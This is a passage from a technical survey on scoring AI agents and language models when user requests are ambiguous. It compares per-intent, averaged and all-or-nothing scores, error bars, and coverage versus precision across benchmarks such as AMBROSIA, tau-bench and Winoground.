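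The key for the first intent is an end state: the calendar has exactly one new event, with the right date, time and duration and with Jack Chen as the attendee, and the only invitation went to him. The key for the second intent is the same with Jack Osei. The benchmark runs the request twice. These are some of the trajectories it might see:

| Trajectory | User means Jack Chen | User means Jack Osei |
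|---|---|---|
| `find_contact("Jack")`, question to the user, `create_event` with the Jack the user names | Pass | Pass |
| `find_contact("Jack")`, question to the user, `create_event` with no attendee, `add_attendee` with the Jack the user names | Pass | Pass |
| `find_contact("Jack")`, `create_event` with Jack Chen | Pass | Fail |

The first two trajectories are different routes to the same goal. A checker that required an exact match with a stored copy of the first would wrongly fail the second. The third trajectory passes under one intent and fails under the other, which is the sign that the agent assumed one meaning.

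Similarity to a stored trajectory doesn't reliably show which differences matter. If the user means Jack Osei, a run that creates the event with Jack Chen may differ from the correct one in a single argument, while a run that creates the event and adds Jack Osei afterwards contains an extra call. A score based only on tool names would rank the wrong run higher. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) therefore reports separately how often an agent chooses the wrong tool and how often it chooses the correct tool but uses it on the wrong person or object.

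The end state also has to include everything the user would care about. Suppose an agent invites Jack Osei, notices its mistake, deletes the event and creates a new one with Jack Chen. The calendar is now correct, but Jack Osei has received an invitation and a cancellation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* flags 337 office runs for side effects, 252 of which also achieved the user's goal.

Designers have several ways to accept different routes to one goal:

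- He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, store tool calls that don't depend on each other as an unordered set, so a system may search for hotels before flights or the other way round. They also removed tools that duplicate each other, such as several flight-search services, so that only one choice of tool is correct.
- CMGUI-Bench, a benchmark of Chinese phone apps from *SecAgent* (2026), stores alternative actions for individual steps. A user can submit a search by tapping the button or by choosing a suggestion, and either counts.
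- Ivanova and colleagues' kitchen-robot dataset stores interchangeable words. If the key contains "fridge|refrigerator", Ivanova and colleagues accept either.
- *RecToolBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that recommend products, provides no stored trajectory for its hardest tasks, because several combinations of parallel and sequential calls can be valid. A language model judges the whole run instead.

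None of these measures tests a second intent. If the benchmark also accepted Jack Osei as an attendee, the agent that never asks would just pass every time.

Another method is to build the reference from runs that have already passed. *AgentLens* (2026) does this for programming agents. It calls a passing run lucky if its process compares badly with the reference, so "lucky" covers more than guessing what a request meant. The rate of lucky passes is 10.7%, or 9.4% excluding coherent, correct runs that took a route missing from the reference. When a request is ambiguous, this method may also treat guesses as examples of good work. If the answer key names Jack Chen, runs that chose him without asking also pass and could enter the reference.

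Checkers that accept too few routes to a correct result can lower scores considerably. Cui and colleagues examined OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks in which a script checks each result. On 361 tasks, the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two annotators reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes would raise the agent's score by about 9 percentage points.

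Some of the rejected runs show why the cause matters. In one, the agent was asked to change Chrome's language to Korean and did so with a terminal command instead of the settings menu. In another, the agent had to identify a photo of Mount Hua and name the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of accepted names. A single user would presumably accept either route in the first case and either name in the second, so the remedy is an answer key that accepts both.

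In the third case, the task was to add a column to a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous task description. If the user doesn't care where the column goes, the answer key should accept both C and D. If some users need it directly beside the others and some want a gap, the benchmark should treat these as two intents and run each separately.

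Cui and colleagues also reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found none that should have failed. This supports the scripts' accuracy, but such a review wouldn't reveal lucky guesses, because they also match the key.

### What agent benchmarks store and count

Few benchmarks for tools, computer interfaces and robots seem to run every intent they store. More often, designers record the alternatives, or at least notice them, and then score each task against one chosen intent.

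*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) comes close to a full per-intent test for robots. Each instruction comes with the set of all valid options and the one the user wants. The robot's planner produces its own set of options, and if there is more than one, the robot asks the user for help. The success rate is the share of tasks for which the planner's set includes the option the user wants. The exact set rate is the share for which that set matches the full set of valid options.

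Suppose a person asks for a soda, and a Coke, a Sprite and an apple are on the counter. A planner that lists only the Coke counts as successful if the stored intent is the Coke, though it may have just guessed correctly. It fails the exact set test because it missed the Sprite. A planner that lists all three items succeeds whichever soda the person wants, but it fails the exact set test because an apple isn't a soda. Only a planner that lists just the Coke and the Sprite passes both tests. The exact set rate checks every intent without additional runs, but it tests only the robot's options, not whether the robot then brings the right can.

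Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, test the final result of robots moving blocks and bowls in a simulator. In one kind of ambiguity, several objects match the description in the instruction. A run succeeds only if the final state matches the user's request, so a robot that asks the wrong question normally fails. The score is based on one request per scene, but the simulator contains every matching object, so a program could list the intents automatically and repeat the run with each object as the target.

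*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a system can work out which object a person is talking about. In one of its test sets, a later message names the object in 49% of the ambiguous conversations. In the rest, the benchmark picks one of two remaining objects or chooses randomly from the candidates, and a scripted user answers every question about that object. The same change would be simple here because the candidates are already known, so the benchmark could test each of them in turn.

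Scoring each intent separately would be much harder in *AmbiBench*. For the instruction "Order a hamburger meal," the stored intent is a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, and the total score reflects the share of the user's requirements that the agent meets. A menu with five burgers, six drinks and a choice of ice would allow 60 complete orders. A designer would have to select a few of them or test the choices of burger, drink and ice separately.

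*Ambig-DS* (2026) tests agents on data-science tasks that require a statistical model but don't make clear what it should optimise. The benchmark scores each result by the intended objective. A language model also reads each finished run five times, and its majority verdict determines whether the agent pursued a different objective. In 5–18% of runs on the ambiguous tasks, depending on the system, the agent built a serious model for a plausible but unintended objective without saying so. Another 8–49% produced only a token result, such as a constant prediction. A per-intent test would also separate these failures, since a run of the first kind could pass under the other objective, while a token result should fail under both.

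RegretBench goes furthest in its scoring, averaging over every stored intent of a request and then over requests. Most of its items are factual questions, but Ta and colleagues also include 377 product searches with more than two candidate products each. Each candidate is a separate intent, so an assistant that always recommends the same product can satisfy only one of the simulated shoppers. But the assistant only has to recommend a product, so there is no shop website to restore or order to cancel before testing the next intent.

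## How should the scores for different intents be combined?

A benchmark that runs each request once per intent produces several pass-or-fail results per request. How it combines them into a total determines how much credit a guess receives.

Suppose the benchmark has N requests, and request r has kᵣ intents. The result sᵣᵢ is 1 if the system passes the run for intent i of request r, and 0 if it fails. Three scores use all of these results:

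- **Cumulative score** = Σᵣ Σᵢ sᵣᵢ / Σᵣ kᵣ. This is the number of successes divided by the number of runs.
- **Per-request average** = (1/N) Σᵣ [(1/kᵣ) Σᵢ sᵣᵢ]. This takes the mean over each request's intents, then the mean over requests.
- **All-intents score** = (1/N) Σᵣ Πᵢ sᵣᵢ. The product is 1 only if the system passes every run for a request, so this is the share of requests with no failures.

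The other two scores need only one run per request:

- **One-intent score** = (1/N) Σᵣ sᵣⱼ, where j is the single intent that the benchmark has chosen for request r.
- **Any-intent score** = (1/N) Σᵣ aᵣ, where aᵣ is 1 if the response fits at least one listed intent, and 0 otherwise.

A small example shows how much these scores can differ. A benchmark has three requests, with one, two and four intents. System A never asks a clarifying question, always assumes the most popular meaning and carries it out perfectly. System B always finds out what the user means and then carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Its errors are independent from run to run and never fit another intent. Each cell gives A's expected score first and B's second, in percent.

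| Score | 1 intent | 2 intents | 4 intents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-intent, popular keys | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 |
| One-intent, random keys | 100 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 25 / 90 | 58 / 90 |
| Any-intent | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 |
| Cumulative | 100 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 25 / 90 | 43 / 90 |
| Per-request average | 100 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 25 / 90 | 58 / 90 |
| All-intents | 100 / 90 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 66 | 33 / 79 |

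A beats B by 10 points both with popular keys and under the any-intent score, although A would fail three of the four users who might have sent the last request. B wins by 32 to 47 points under all three scores that use every run.

### What averaging does to a guess

For A, as for any system, the average score across a request's intents equals the expected score when the benchmark picks one intent at random as the key. If the benchmark draws each of k intents with probability 1/k, the expected score is the sum of (1/k)sᵢ, which is the average of the intent scores sᵢ. RegretBench relies on this equivalence, since Ta and colleagues define the hidden intent as a uniform draw from the request's list. The equal weights are an assumption, since users may not mean each intent equally often.

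Averaging removes the 42-point advantage that A got from popular keys, because there is no longer a key to choose. It doesn't lower a guesser's expected score below what random keys would give.

Averaging also removes the noise from randomly picking one intent per request as the answer key. On 100 two-intent requests, a system that always guesses could by luck outscore one that asks a good question on 6 and guesses on the rest. With averaging, if both execute perfectly, they always score exactly 50% and 53%, because a fixed guess passes one of a request's two runs, while a good question lets the system pass both.

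Some noise remains if a system picks a meaning separately in each run. It may pass both runs for a request or neither, so its average over the 100 requests has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

However, a system that guesses still earns half a point on every two-intent request. A system that always asks for clarification, understands the reply and then makes a mistake half the time would also average 50%. The second system could raise its score by making fewer mistakes, but the first already executes perfectly and can improve only by finding out what its users mean.

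### Requiring every intent to pass

Of the five scores, only the all-intents score is zero when a system makes the same guess in every run of an ambiguous request. That guess fits one intent, so the system fails the runs for all the others.

Xu, Lin and Ma report both an average and an all-or-nothing score on AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous questions about databases. The average score, recall, is the share of interpretations for which a system returns a correct query. The all-or-nothing score, AllFound, is the share of questions for which it returns correct queries for every interpretation. They test 90 ambiguous questions, 30 with three interpretations and the rest with two. A system that returned exactly one correct query per question would find 90 of the 210 interpretations, or 43%, but its AllFound score would be zero.

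A system that guesses one intent can still get a respectable all-intents score if the benchmark includes unambiguous requests. All of A's 33% comes from the request with one intent. In the AmbigQA test set that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, 40% of the questions are unambiguous, so a system that always gave one correct answer would have an all-intents score of 40%. Reporting the ambiguous questions separately would show that it scored 0% on them.

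A system that guesses at random can pass every intent by luck if each has a separate run. Suppose it assumes intent i with probability gᵢ, independently in each run. Even with perfect execution, its chance of passing all k runs is the product g₁g₂…gₖ. The probabilities add up to 1, so their arithmetic mean is 1/k. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, which gives:

(g₁g₂…gₖ)^(1/k) ≤ 1/k, and therefore g₁g₂…gₖ ≤ k^(−k)

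The limit is 25% for two intents, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four. A guesser reaches it only by choosing every intent equally often. If it chooses one of two intents 70% of the time, its chance falls to 21%, and if it always chooses the same one, its chance is zero.

This bound requires the runs to be independent. A system with memory of earlier runs could avoid assuming the same meaning twice. It would then have one chance in k! of putting the meanings in the right order, which is 50% for two intents and 4.2% for four. Each run should therefore start with an empty memory.

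A benchmark that runs each intent several times can estimate the chance that a system passes all of a request's intents by multiplying their pass rates, then averaging the products over requests. If a request has two intents, a system that guesses at random passes half its runs for each and scores 25%, while a system that always makes the same guess passes every run for one intent and none for the other, and scores zero.

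### The cost to systems that understand

System B never mistakes a user's intent, but its all-intents score is 11 points below its average score. If a system carries out each run correctly with probability p, it passes a request with k intents with probability p^k. For B, this probability is 81% with two intents, 66% with four, and less than 1% with 46, the longest list in AmbigQA.

These figures assume that B's errors are independent. If B tended to fail all the runs for a request together, perhaps because it lacked some fact they all required, fewer requests would contain a failure and its all-intents score could be as high as 90%. If its errors were spread across as many requests as possible, the score could be as low as 77%. For tests that group similar questions, *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) derives the range of all-or-nothing scores possible at a given accuracy,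 so that researchers can judge one in light of the other.

Two systems can also produce the same pattern of passes and fails for different reasons. On two-intent requests, a random guesser with perfect execution passes half of its runs and a quarter of its requests. So does a system that always asks for clarification and then executes correctly half the time. Running disambiguated versions of the requests would distinguish them, since the guesser would score 100% and the other system 50%.

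### Requests with many intents

The cumulative score and the per-request average differ only in how they weight requests. In the example, the request with four intents accounts for four of the seven runs, so A's cumulative score is 15 points lower than its per-request average.

The choice between a cumulative score and a per-request average can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system handles the first two requests perfectly but fails every run of the third, while another succeeds only on the third. The first system has the lower cumulative score, 43% to 57%, but the higher per-request average, 67% to 33%.

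In Zhang and colleagues' test set, 60% of the questions are ambiguous, but they account for about 85% of the question-intent pairs. A system that gave one correct answer to every question would have a cumulative score of about 38% and a per-request average of at least 56%.

The per-request average is usually easier to defend. The number of intents listed for a request depends partly on how thoroughly annotators searched and how finely they divided the meanings, and neither makes the request more common or more important. The cumulative score makes sense if each listed intent represents about the same number of users.

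A benchmark's description needs to state whether it reports the cumulative score or the per-request average. RegretBench's success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. If each intent gets the same number of runs, this is the cumulative score. If each request gets the same number of runs, with intents drawn at random, it equals the per-request average in expectation.

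### Error bars

The intents of one request share a topic and often background facts, so their results aren't independent. A system that knows nothing about the Rolling Stones will probably fail both runs of the Gimme Shelter question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. If researchers treat every question as an independent observation, their error bars are likely to be too narrow.

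*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should decide whether to group observations based on how they drew the sample or assigned the treatments. Designers of an ambiguity benchmark normally select requests and then include every listed intent of each one. The request is therefore the unit of sampling, so the error bars should be based on differences between requests.

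For the per-request average, let zᵣ be the mean result over the intents of request r, and z̄ the mean of these over all N requests. The standard error is:

SE = √[Σᵣ (zᵣ − z̄)² / (N(N − 1))]

*Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether language models refer people to professional help, applies this formula to questions about depression and anxiety. The researchers rephrased each item five times and placed some of them in different contexts. For the tests involving context, they averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms and used those 42 averages as the sample, which they describe as a conservative choice.

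Treating every run as independent can make error bars too narrow or too wide. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests with two intents each, and a system passes half of its 200 runs. The usual formula for independent runs gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But if the system always passes both runs of a request or neither, there are only 100 independent results, and the correct standard error is about 5 points. If the system guesses the same intent in both runs of a request and so passes exactly one, every zᵣ is ½ and the correct standard error is zero.

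The cumulative score requires a slightly different calculation because requests with more intents weigh more. If s̄ is the overall success rate, the standard error is:

SE = √[Σᵣ (Σᵢ (sᵣᵢ − s̄))²] / Σᵣ kᵣ

Treating runs as independent could make the error bar much too narrow on Zhang and colleagues' test set. If a system always served either all of a question's users or none of them, and its chance of serving them didn't depend on how many there were, the correct error bar would be at least 1.8 times as wide. The all-intents score avoids this problem because it has one result per request.

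### Grouped scoring in other tests

Researchers had used all-or-nothing scoring against other kinds of guessing for years. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) deals with visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Models often did well by giving the most common answer to a question while paying little attention to the image. The researchers therefore asked people to pick, from 24 similar images, one for which the same question had a different answer. A fixed answer could then be right for only one image in each pair, just as a fixed guess about an ambiguous request can be right for only one of its meanings.

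The HieCoAtt model, trained on the older, unbalanced data, scored 50.3% on individual questions but answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten about 25% of pairs right, though this comparison is rough because the accuracy figure depends on ten people's answers. The model gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs, which explains most of the shortfall.

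Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended scoring by pairs to larger groups. They made small changes to existing test items, usually ones that changed the correct answer. A model is consistent on a group only if it gets the original and all the altered items right. In NLVR2, one of their ten datasets, a model judges whether a sentence about two images is true. The model LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the altered items, but was consistent on only 30.1% of groups.

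Much of that last drop may come from ordinary errors. The groups contain about three items on average, and a model with those two accuracies and independent errors would be consistent on roughly 28% of the groups. A low all-or-nothing score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model gives fixed answers.

Sometimes it can be worked out from the figures. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of paired sentences, such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" instead of "feared". The model has to decide who "they" refers to, and the answer is different in each. *Back to Square One* (2021) tested a version of RoBERTa on 272 of these sentences, which form 136 pairs. The model got 89.7% of the sentences right, and both sentences right in 79.4% of the pairs. It therefore made 28 errors and failed 28 pairs,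 so every failed pair contains exactly one error. In each of those pairs, the model must have given the same answer for both sentences.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites that work as a reason for scoring items together. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. For the text score, a model must prefer the right caption for both images. For the group score, it must also prefer the right image for both captions. The model VinVL had a text score of 37.75% but a group score of 14.50%, while people had a group score of 85.50%.

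Random choice gives 25% on the text score, the same as the limit for guessing two intents in separate runs. It gives 16.67% on the group score, which requires a model to rate both correct combinations of image and caption above both incorrect ones. Only 4 of the 24 possible orders of these four combinations meet this requirement.

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the group score underestimates what models can do. Their alternative picks the pairing of images and captions with the highest total rating, so a model succeeds if its ratings of the two correct combinations add up to more than those of the incorrect ones. This raised GPT-4.1's result on Winoground from 69.75% to 91.38%. The method relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images. An assistant has no such information about an ambiguous request because it deals with each user separately,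 so this objection doesn't apply to the all-intents score.

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses the all-or-nothing rule to counter models' preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice tests. In its CircularEval method, a question with four options appears four times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and the model gets credit only if it is right every time. A model that always answers "A" gets no credit, and one that picks a letter at random passes a question with a probability of 4^(−4), or 0.4%. GPT-4v, OpenAI's image model at the time, scored 85.1% with a single attempt per question and 74.3% with CircularEval.

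The stricter rule also changed the ranking of some models. Qwen-VL-Plus beat LLaVA-v1.5-13B by 3.7 points with a single attempt but trailed it by 4.3 points under CircularEval. To save money, Liu and colleagues skip the remaining attempts after a failure. A benchmark that only needs an all-intents score could do the same, but it would then lack the results needed to compute the two averages.

### Current rules for groups

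Designers still use the all-or-nothing rule. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives a point for group accuracy only if a model correctly answers two questions about each of two images. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) applies the rule to several of its visual tests. For example, it turns a question with five options into five yes-or-no questions, and a model must answer all five correctly. The rule and other format changes lowered the average chance of passing by guessing from 22.47% to 2.89%. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test about brief events in videos, shuffles the options of a question into as many orders as there are options, and a model must choose the correct option in every order.

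*MangaUB* (2024), a test of understanding comics, adds a milder rule. Its questions have up to seven options, which makes CircularEval much stricter than it was with four. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* therefore also reports whether the model's most frequent answer is correct.

A similar rule for ambiguous requests could require a system to pass more than half of the intents. A fixed guess would still score zero, because it passes only one intent and each request has at least two. System B would pass the request with four intents 95% of the time instead of 66%, and its total would rise from 79% to 89%, while System A's would stay at 33%. But a random guesser's chance of passing that request would rise from 0.4% to 5%, and a system could ignore one of the four intents and still pass.

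*Video-MME-v2* (2026) puts related questions about videos into groups of four and squares the share of each group that a model gets right. Two correct answers out of four earn a quarter of a point instead of half a point. This rule gives A 44% and B 86% when applied to the intents in the example. It reduces the credit for a guess but doesn't remove it.

Many designers report several scores. *Video-MME-v2* includes average accuracy alongside the squared score, and *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) uses that average as its main figure for the benchmark, with the group score in brackets. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about ordinary and infrared video from aircraft, uses the squared share as its main measure of consistency. It also reports the plain share and the all-or-nothing score for a selection of models, and finds broadly the same order under all three. The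 order may differ for ambiguous requests, because a system that always guesses the same intent can have a decent average and an all-or-nothing score of zero.

### Repeating the same goal

Benchmarks for agents often use a measure that looks like the all-intents score but tests something else. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If a system has succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

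pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The better-known pass@k instead requires only one of the k attempts to succeed.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses τ-bench to measure consistency.

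The simulated user in τ-bench has the same goal in every attempt, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Yao and colleagues refined the user's instructions until each task had a single possible outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates for remaining ambiguity.

Repeating one goal therefore measures reliability but can't show whether a system always guesses the same meaning. If the answer key uses the popular meaning, System A passes every attempt, so its pass^8 is 100%. System B, which understands every user but makes a mistake in one run out of ten, scores 43%.

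## How should a response that gives several answers be scored?

A system can answer several meanings of an ambiguous request instead of guessing one or asking for clarification. The benchmark needs only one run per request, since it can check the same response against the answer key for every intent. But the response may leave out some meanings or include answers that fit none of them, so pass or fail no longer describes it.

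Suppose a request has k listed intents. The response contains m different answers, and h of them are correct, each for a different intent. Two measures describe the result:

- **Coverage** = h / k, the share of listed intents that the response gets right. Many papers call this recall.
- **Precision** = h / m, the share of the response's answers that are right.

Xu, Lin and Ma give an example from text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a database query: a request for "the average rental price per day" of films. If one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, the average of their daily prices is ($3 + $1) / 2, or $2.00. The average price divided by the average duration is $6 / 4, or $1.50. An analyst could reasonably want either figure, so the request has two intents.

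| Response | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 50% | 100% |
| $2.00 and $1.50 | 100% | 100% |
| $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $3.00 and $6.00 | 100% | 40% |
| $6.00 | 0% | 0% |

The third response also gives the lowest daily price, the highest daily price and the average price of a whole rental, none of which fits the request.

### The loophole in each measure

Coverage never falls when a response adds another answer, so a system can raise it by listing as many answers as it can. Precision instead favors giving only one answer, because a single correct guess gets full marks and a second answer can only keep the score the same or lower it. If a system always gives one answer, its precision on ambiguous requests equals its any-intent score.

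Combining the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean, doesn't solve the problem. The response with five figures serves both users but has an F1 of 57%, lower than the 67% for a correct guess at one of the two meanings.

A better test mixes ambiguous and clear requests without labeling them, and measures coverage on the ambiguous requests and precision on the clear ones. If the user asks for the average price divided by the average duration, only $1.50 is right, and a response that also gives $2.00 has a precision of 50%. Always giving one answer limits coverage to 50% on requests with two intents, and always giving two limits precision to 50% on clear requests. To do well on both measures, a system has to distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones.

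### AMBROSIA and the habit of giving one answer

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, built a text-to-SQL benchmark with several correct queries for each ambiguous question. It covers three kinds of ambiguity:

- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" can ask for each gym's own classes or for the classes that all gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract, the contract can apply to both groups or only to the editors.
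- **Vagueness.** A question about which banking institution issued a product can refer to the bank, the branch or both.

The questions had to stay ambiguous even when a system could see the database, so Saparina and Lapata used a language model to generate suitable databases. The data for the gym question, for example, had to include a class that several gyms share. They kept a question only if its queries returned different, non-empty results. Human annotators wrote the ambiguous questions and a clear version for each meaning. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 clear ones across 846 databases.

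When instructed to write a query for every meaning, Llama3-70B, the best model in 2024, reached 31% recall on ambiguous questions and 64.5% on clear ones. It found every meaning for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. Its recall on clear questions was nearly the same, 66%, when it received ordinary instructions and submitted its five most likely queries.

These results are close to what a system would get by answering one meaning per question. One correct query per question would cover 1,277 of the 2,965 meanings, for a recall of 43%. If 64.5% of those queries were right, recall would be about 28%, and Llama3-70B's actual recall was 30.7%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 27.3%, and its actual recall was 27.1%.

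Llama3-70B also strongly favored certain readings. For attachment questions, 98% of its correct queries applied the condition to both groups. For scope questions, 84% of its correct queries treated each gym separately. If a benchmark had stored only these readings, the model would have seemed much better at handling ambiguous questions.

Precision differed much less, at 42.7% on ambiguous questions and 49.4% on clear ones. Saparina and Lapata point out that a single correct query earns full precision on either kind.

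A model can miss a meaning because it didn't notice it or because it couldn't write the query, and recall doesn't distinguish between the two. Llama3-70B found only 24% of the right queries for attachment questions even when the wording was clear, so much of its low score on the ambiguous versions probably came from trouble writing the queries.

### Checking that the model could have given the other answer

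Xu, Lin and Ma use their 204 request sets as a control to separate these two explanations. They give the model the open request and its two specific versions separately, each time with the same instructions to state any important assumption and provide SQL for other meanings the request supports. The model can return one main query and up to two alternatives.

The main result counts only the sets in which the model answered both specific requests correctly. If it leaves out a meaning on the open request, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason, because it has already written a correct query for that meaning. In these sets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both meanings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

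When a model missed a meaning of an open request, the control request that specified that meaning got a correct answer in 72–94% of cases, depending on the model. The models could therefore have given most of the missing answers.

All four models answered the open film request with the average of the daily prices. Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave the other figure. Xu, Lin and Ma score mentioning the choice and giving the second answer separately, because a warning alone still leaves the user with work to do. The models mentioned a choice in 38–70% of all sets. When a model mentioned it and could compute both meanings, it still gave only one answer in 10–65% of cases.

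How often Sonnet returned both meanings varied widely with the kind of choice. It did so in 68% of the sets about how to average, 43% of those about what to count, and one of the 22 about ties. The choice about ties may be easy to overlook because a query's treatment of them depends on a detail of the SQL that the request doesn't mention.

Unneeded answers were a much smaller problem. On the specific requests, no model offered the meaning that the wording ruled out, and each model wrongly described the choice as open in at most one of its 204 responses. Some responses included alternatives on other points, which the study doesn't count as errors. These models could therefore list far more meanings before listing too many became their main fault.

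The same pattern appears on AMBROSIA. Xu, Lin and Ma gave the four models 120 of its ambiguous questions. Even when a model had answered every clear version of a question correctly, it covered every meaning of the ambiguous version in only 12–28% of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with Llama3-70B's 1.9%, because that figure includes questions the model lacked the skill to answer.

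Repeating the request is a poor substitute for asking the model to consider alternatives. On 55 request sets, the researchers took five samples of plain SQL from each model. No model's five samples contained both meanings in more than 14 sets. A single response from Sonnet with an explanation contained both meanings in 34 sets.

If models can usually compute the missing answer, a better procedure should help without a stronger model. Xu, Lin and Ma propose Decide-Then-Answer, in which a first call lists the meanings of the request and a separate call then answers each of them. If the first call finds only one meaning, the system gives only one answer. They compared this method with several others on 111 of the request sets. The table gives percentages for Sonnet first and GPT-6 Sol second.

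| Method | Open requests with both meanings answered | Precision on specific requests |
|---|---|---|
| One answer only | 0 / 0 | 98.2 / 82.9 |
| One call that asks for every meaning | 58 / 42 | 94.6 / 83.3 |
| The same call three times | 65 / 54 | 92.0 / 82.6 |
| Rewrite each meaning as a short question, then answer it | 9 / 32 | 18.6 / 67.3 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 70 / 56 | 96.1 / 93.7 |

Sonnet has its highest precision in the first row, where it never serves both users. The method that rewrites each meaning does badly here because its short questions often leave out other requirements of the request. On AMBROSIA, whose questions are simpler, it answered every meaning of an ambiguous question 8.3 percentage points more often than Decide-Then-Answer did. But its precision on clear questions was 19.2 points lower, because it has no step for recognising them.

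Each request set in the test checks only two meanings of one choice, so the test gives no credit for a valid third meaning and doesn't cover requests that leave two choices open at once.

### Training for coverage and precision together

Developers can also use the two measures as training goals. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

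The reward depends on the request. A program first matches the model's answers with the correct ones, using each at most once, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. It then adds up how similar the matched pairs are. For SQL, the similarity is 1 if the two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. With A as the set of correct answers, P as the set of answers given and S as the total similarity, the rewards are:

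- ambiguous request: S / |A|, which is coverage
- clear request: S / |P|, which is precision

The model isn't told which formula applies, so it has to work out whether the request is ambiguous. Training requires only the correct answers, not written interpretations or clarifying questions.

These are the results on AMBROSIA, in percent. The supervised model is the same small model, trained to imitate correct responses.

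| Model | Coverage, ambiguous | All meanings found | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 22.5 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 46.2 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 68.5 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning found every meaning for 15 percentage points more questions than the supervised model did, with the same precision on clear questions. The gap was larger on AmbiQT, another text-to-SQL benchmark that neither model had seen in training, where the reinforcement learning model found every meaning for 49.1% of questions and the supervised model for 9.1%.

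The method was less successful on Abg-CoQA, where the questions are about short passages and depend on earlier turns of a conversation. It raised coverage on ambiguous questions from 62.3% to 78.1%, but precision on clear questions stayed at about 41%. Since the model found the right answer to 90.9% of the clear questions, it must have given roughly two answers to each on average. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake, but an ordinary clear question doesn't need a second answer.

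The training mix may have encouraged this, since it had three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Suppose a model can't tell whether a question has one meaning or two, but its first answer is always right and its second is right whenever a second meaning exists. Giving one answer scores ½ on an ambiguous question and 1 on a clear one, while giving two scores 1 and ½. With three ambiguous questions in four, two answers average 0.875 and one answer averages 0.625. If only one question in four were ambiguous, these averages would be reversed. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used the same one for AMBROSIA. The program could check AMBROSIA answers exactly by running the queries, whereas for Abg-CoQA it compared the words of the answers.

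The interpretations also don't affect the reward. A response that gave $2.00 and $1.50 but swapped their interpretations would earn full marks and mislead both users. Saparina and Lapata therefore had three people judge whether each interpretation matched its answer for 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset. The judges accepted 90.0% of the interpretation-answer pairs for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for AMBROSIA. They accepted a pair if the interpretation explained the answer, even when the answer was wrong, so these figures measure only whether users can tell which question each answer addresses.

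### How search engines met the problem first

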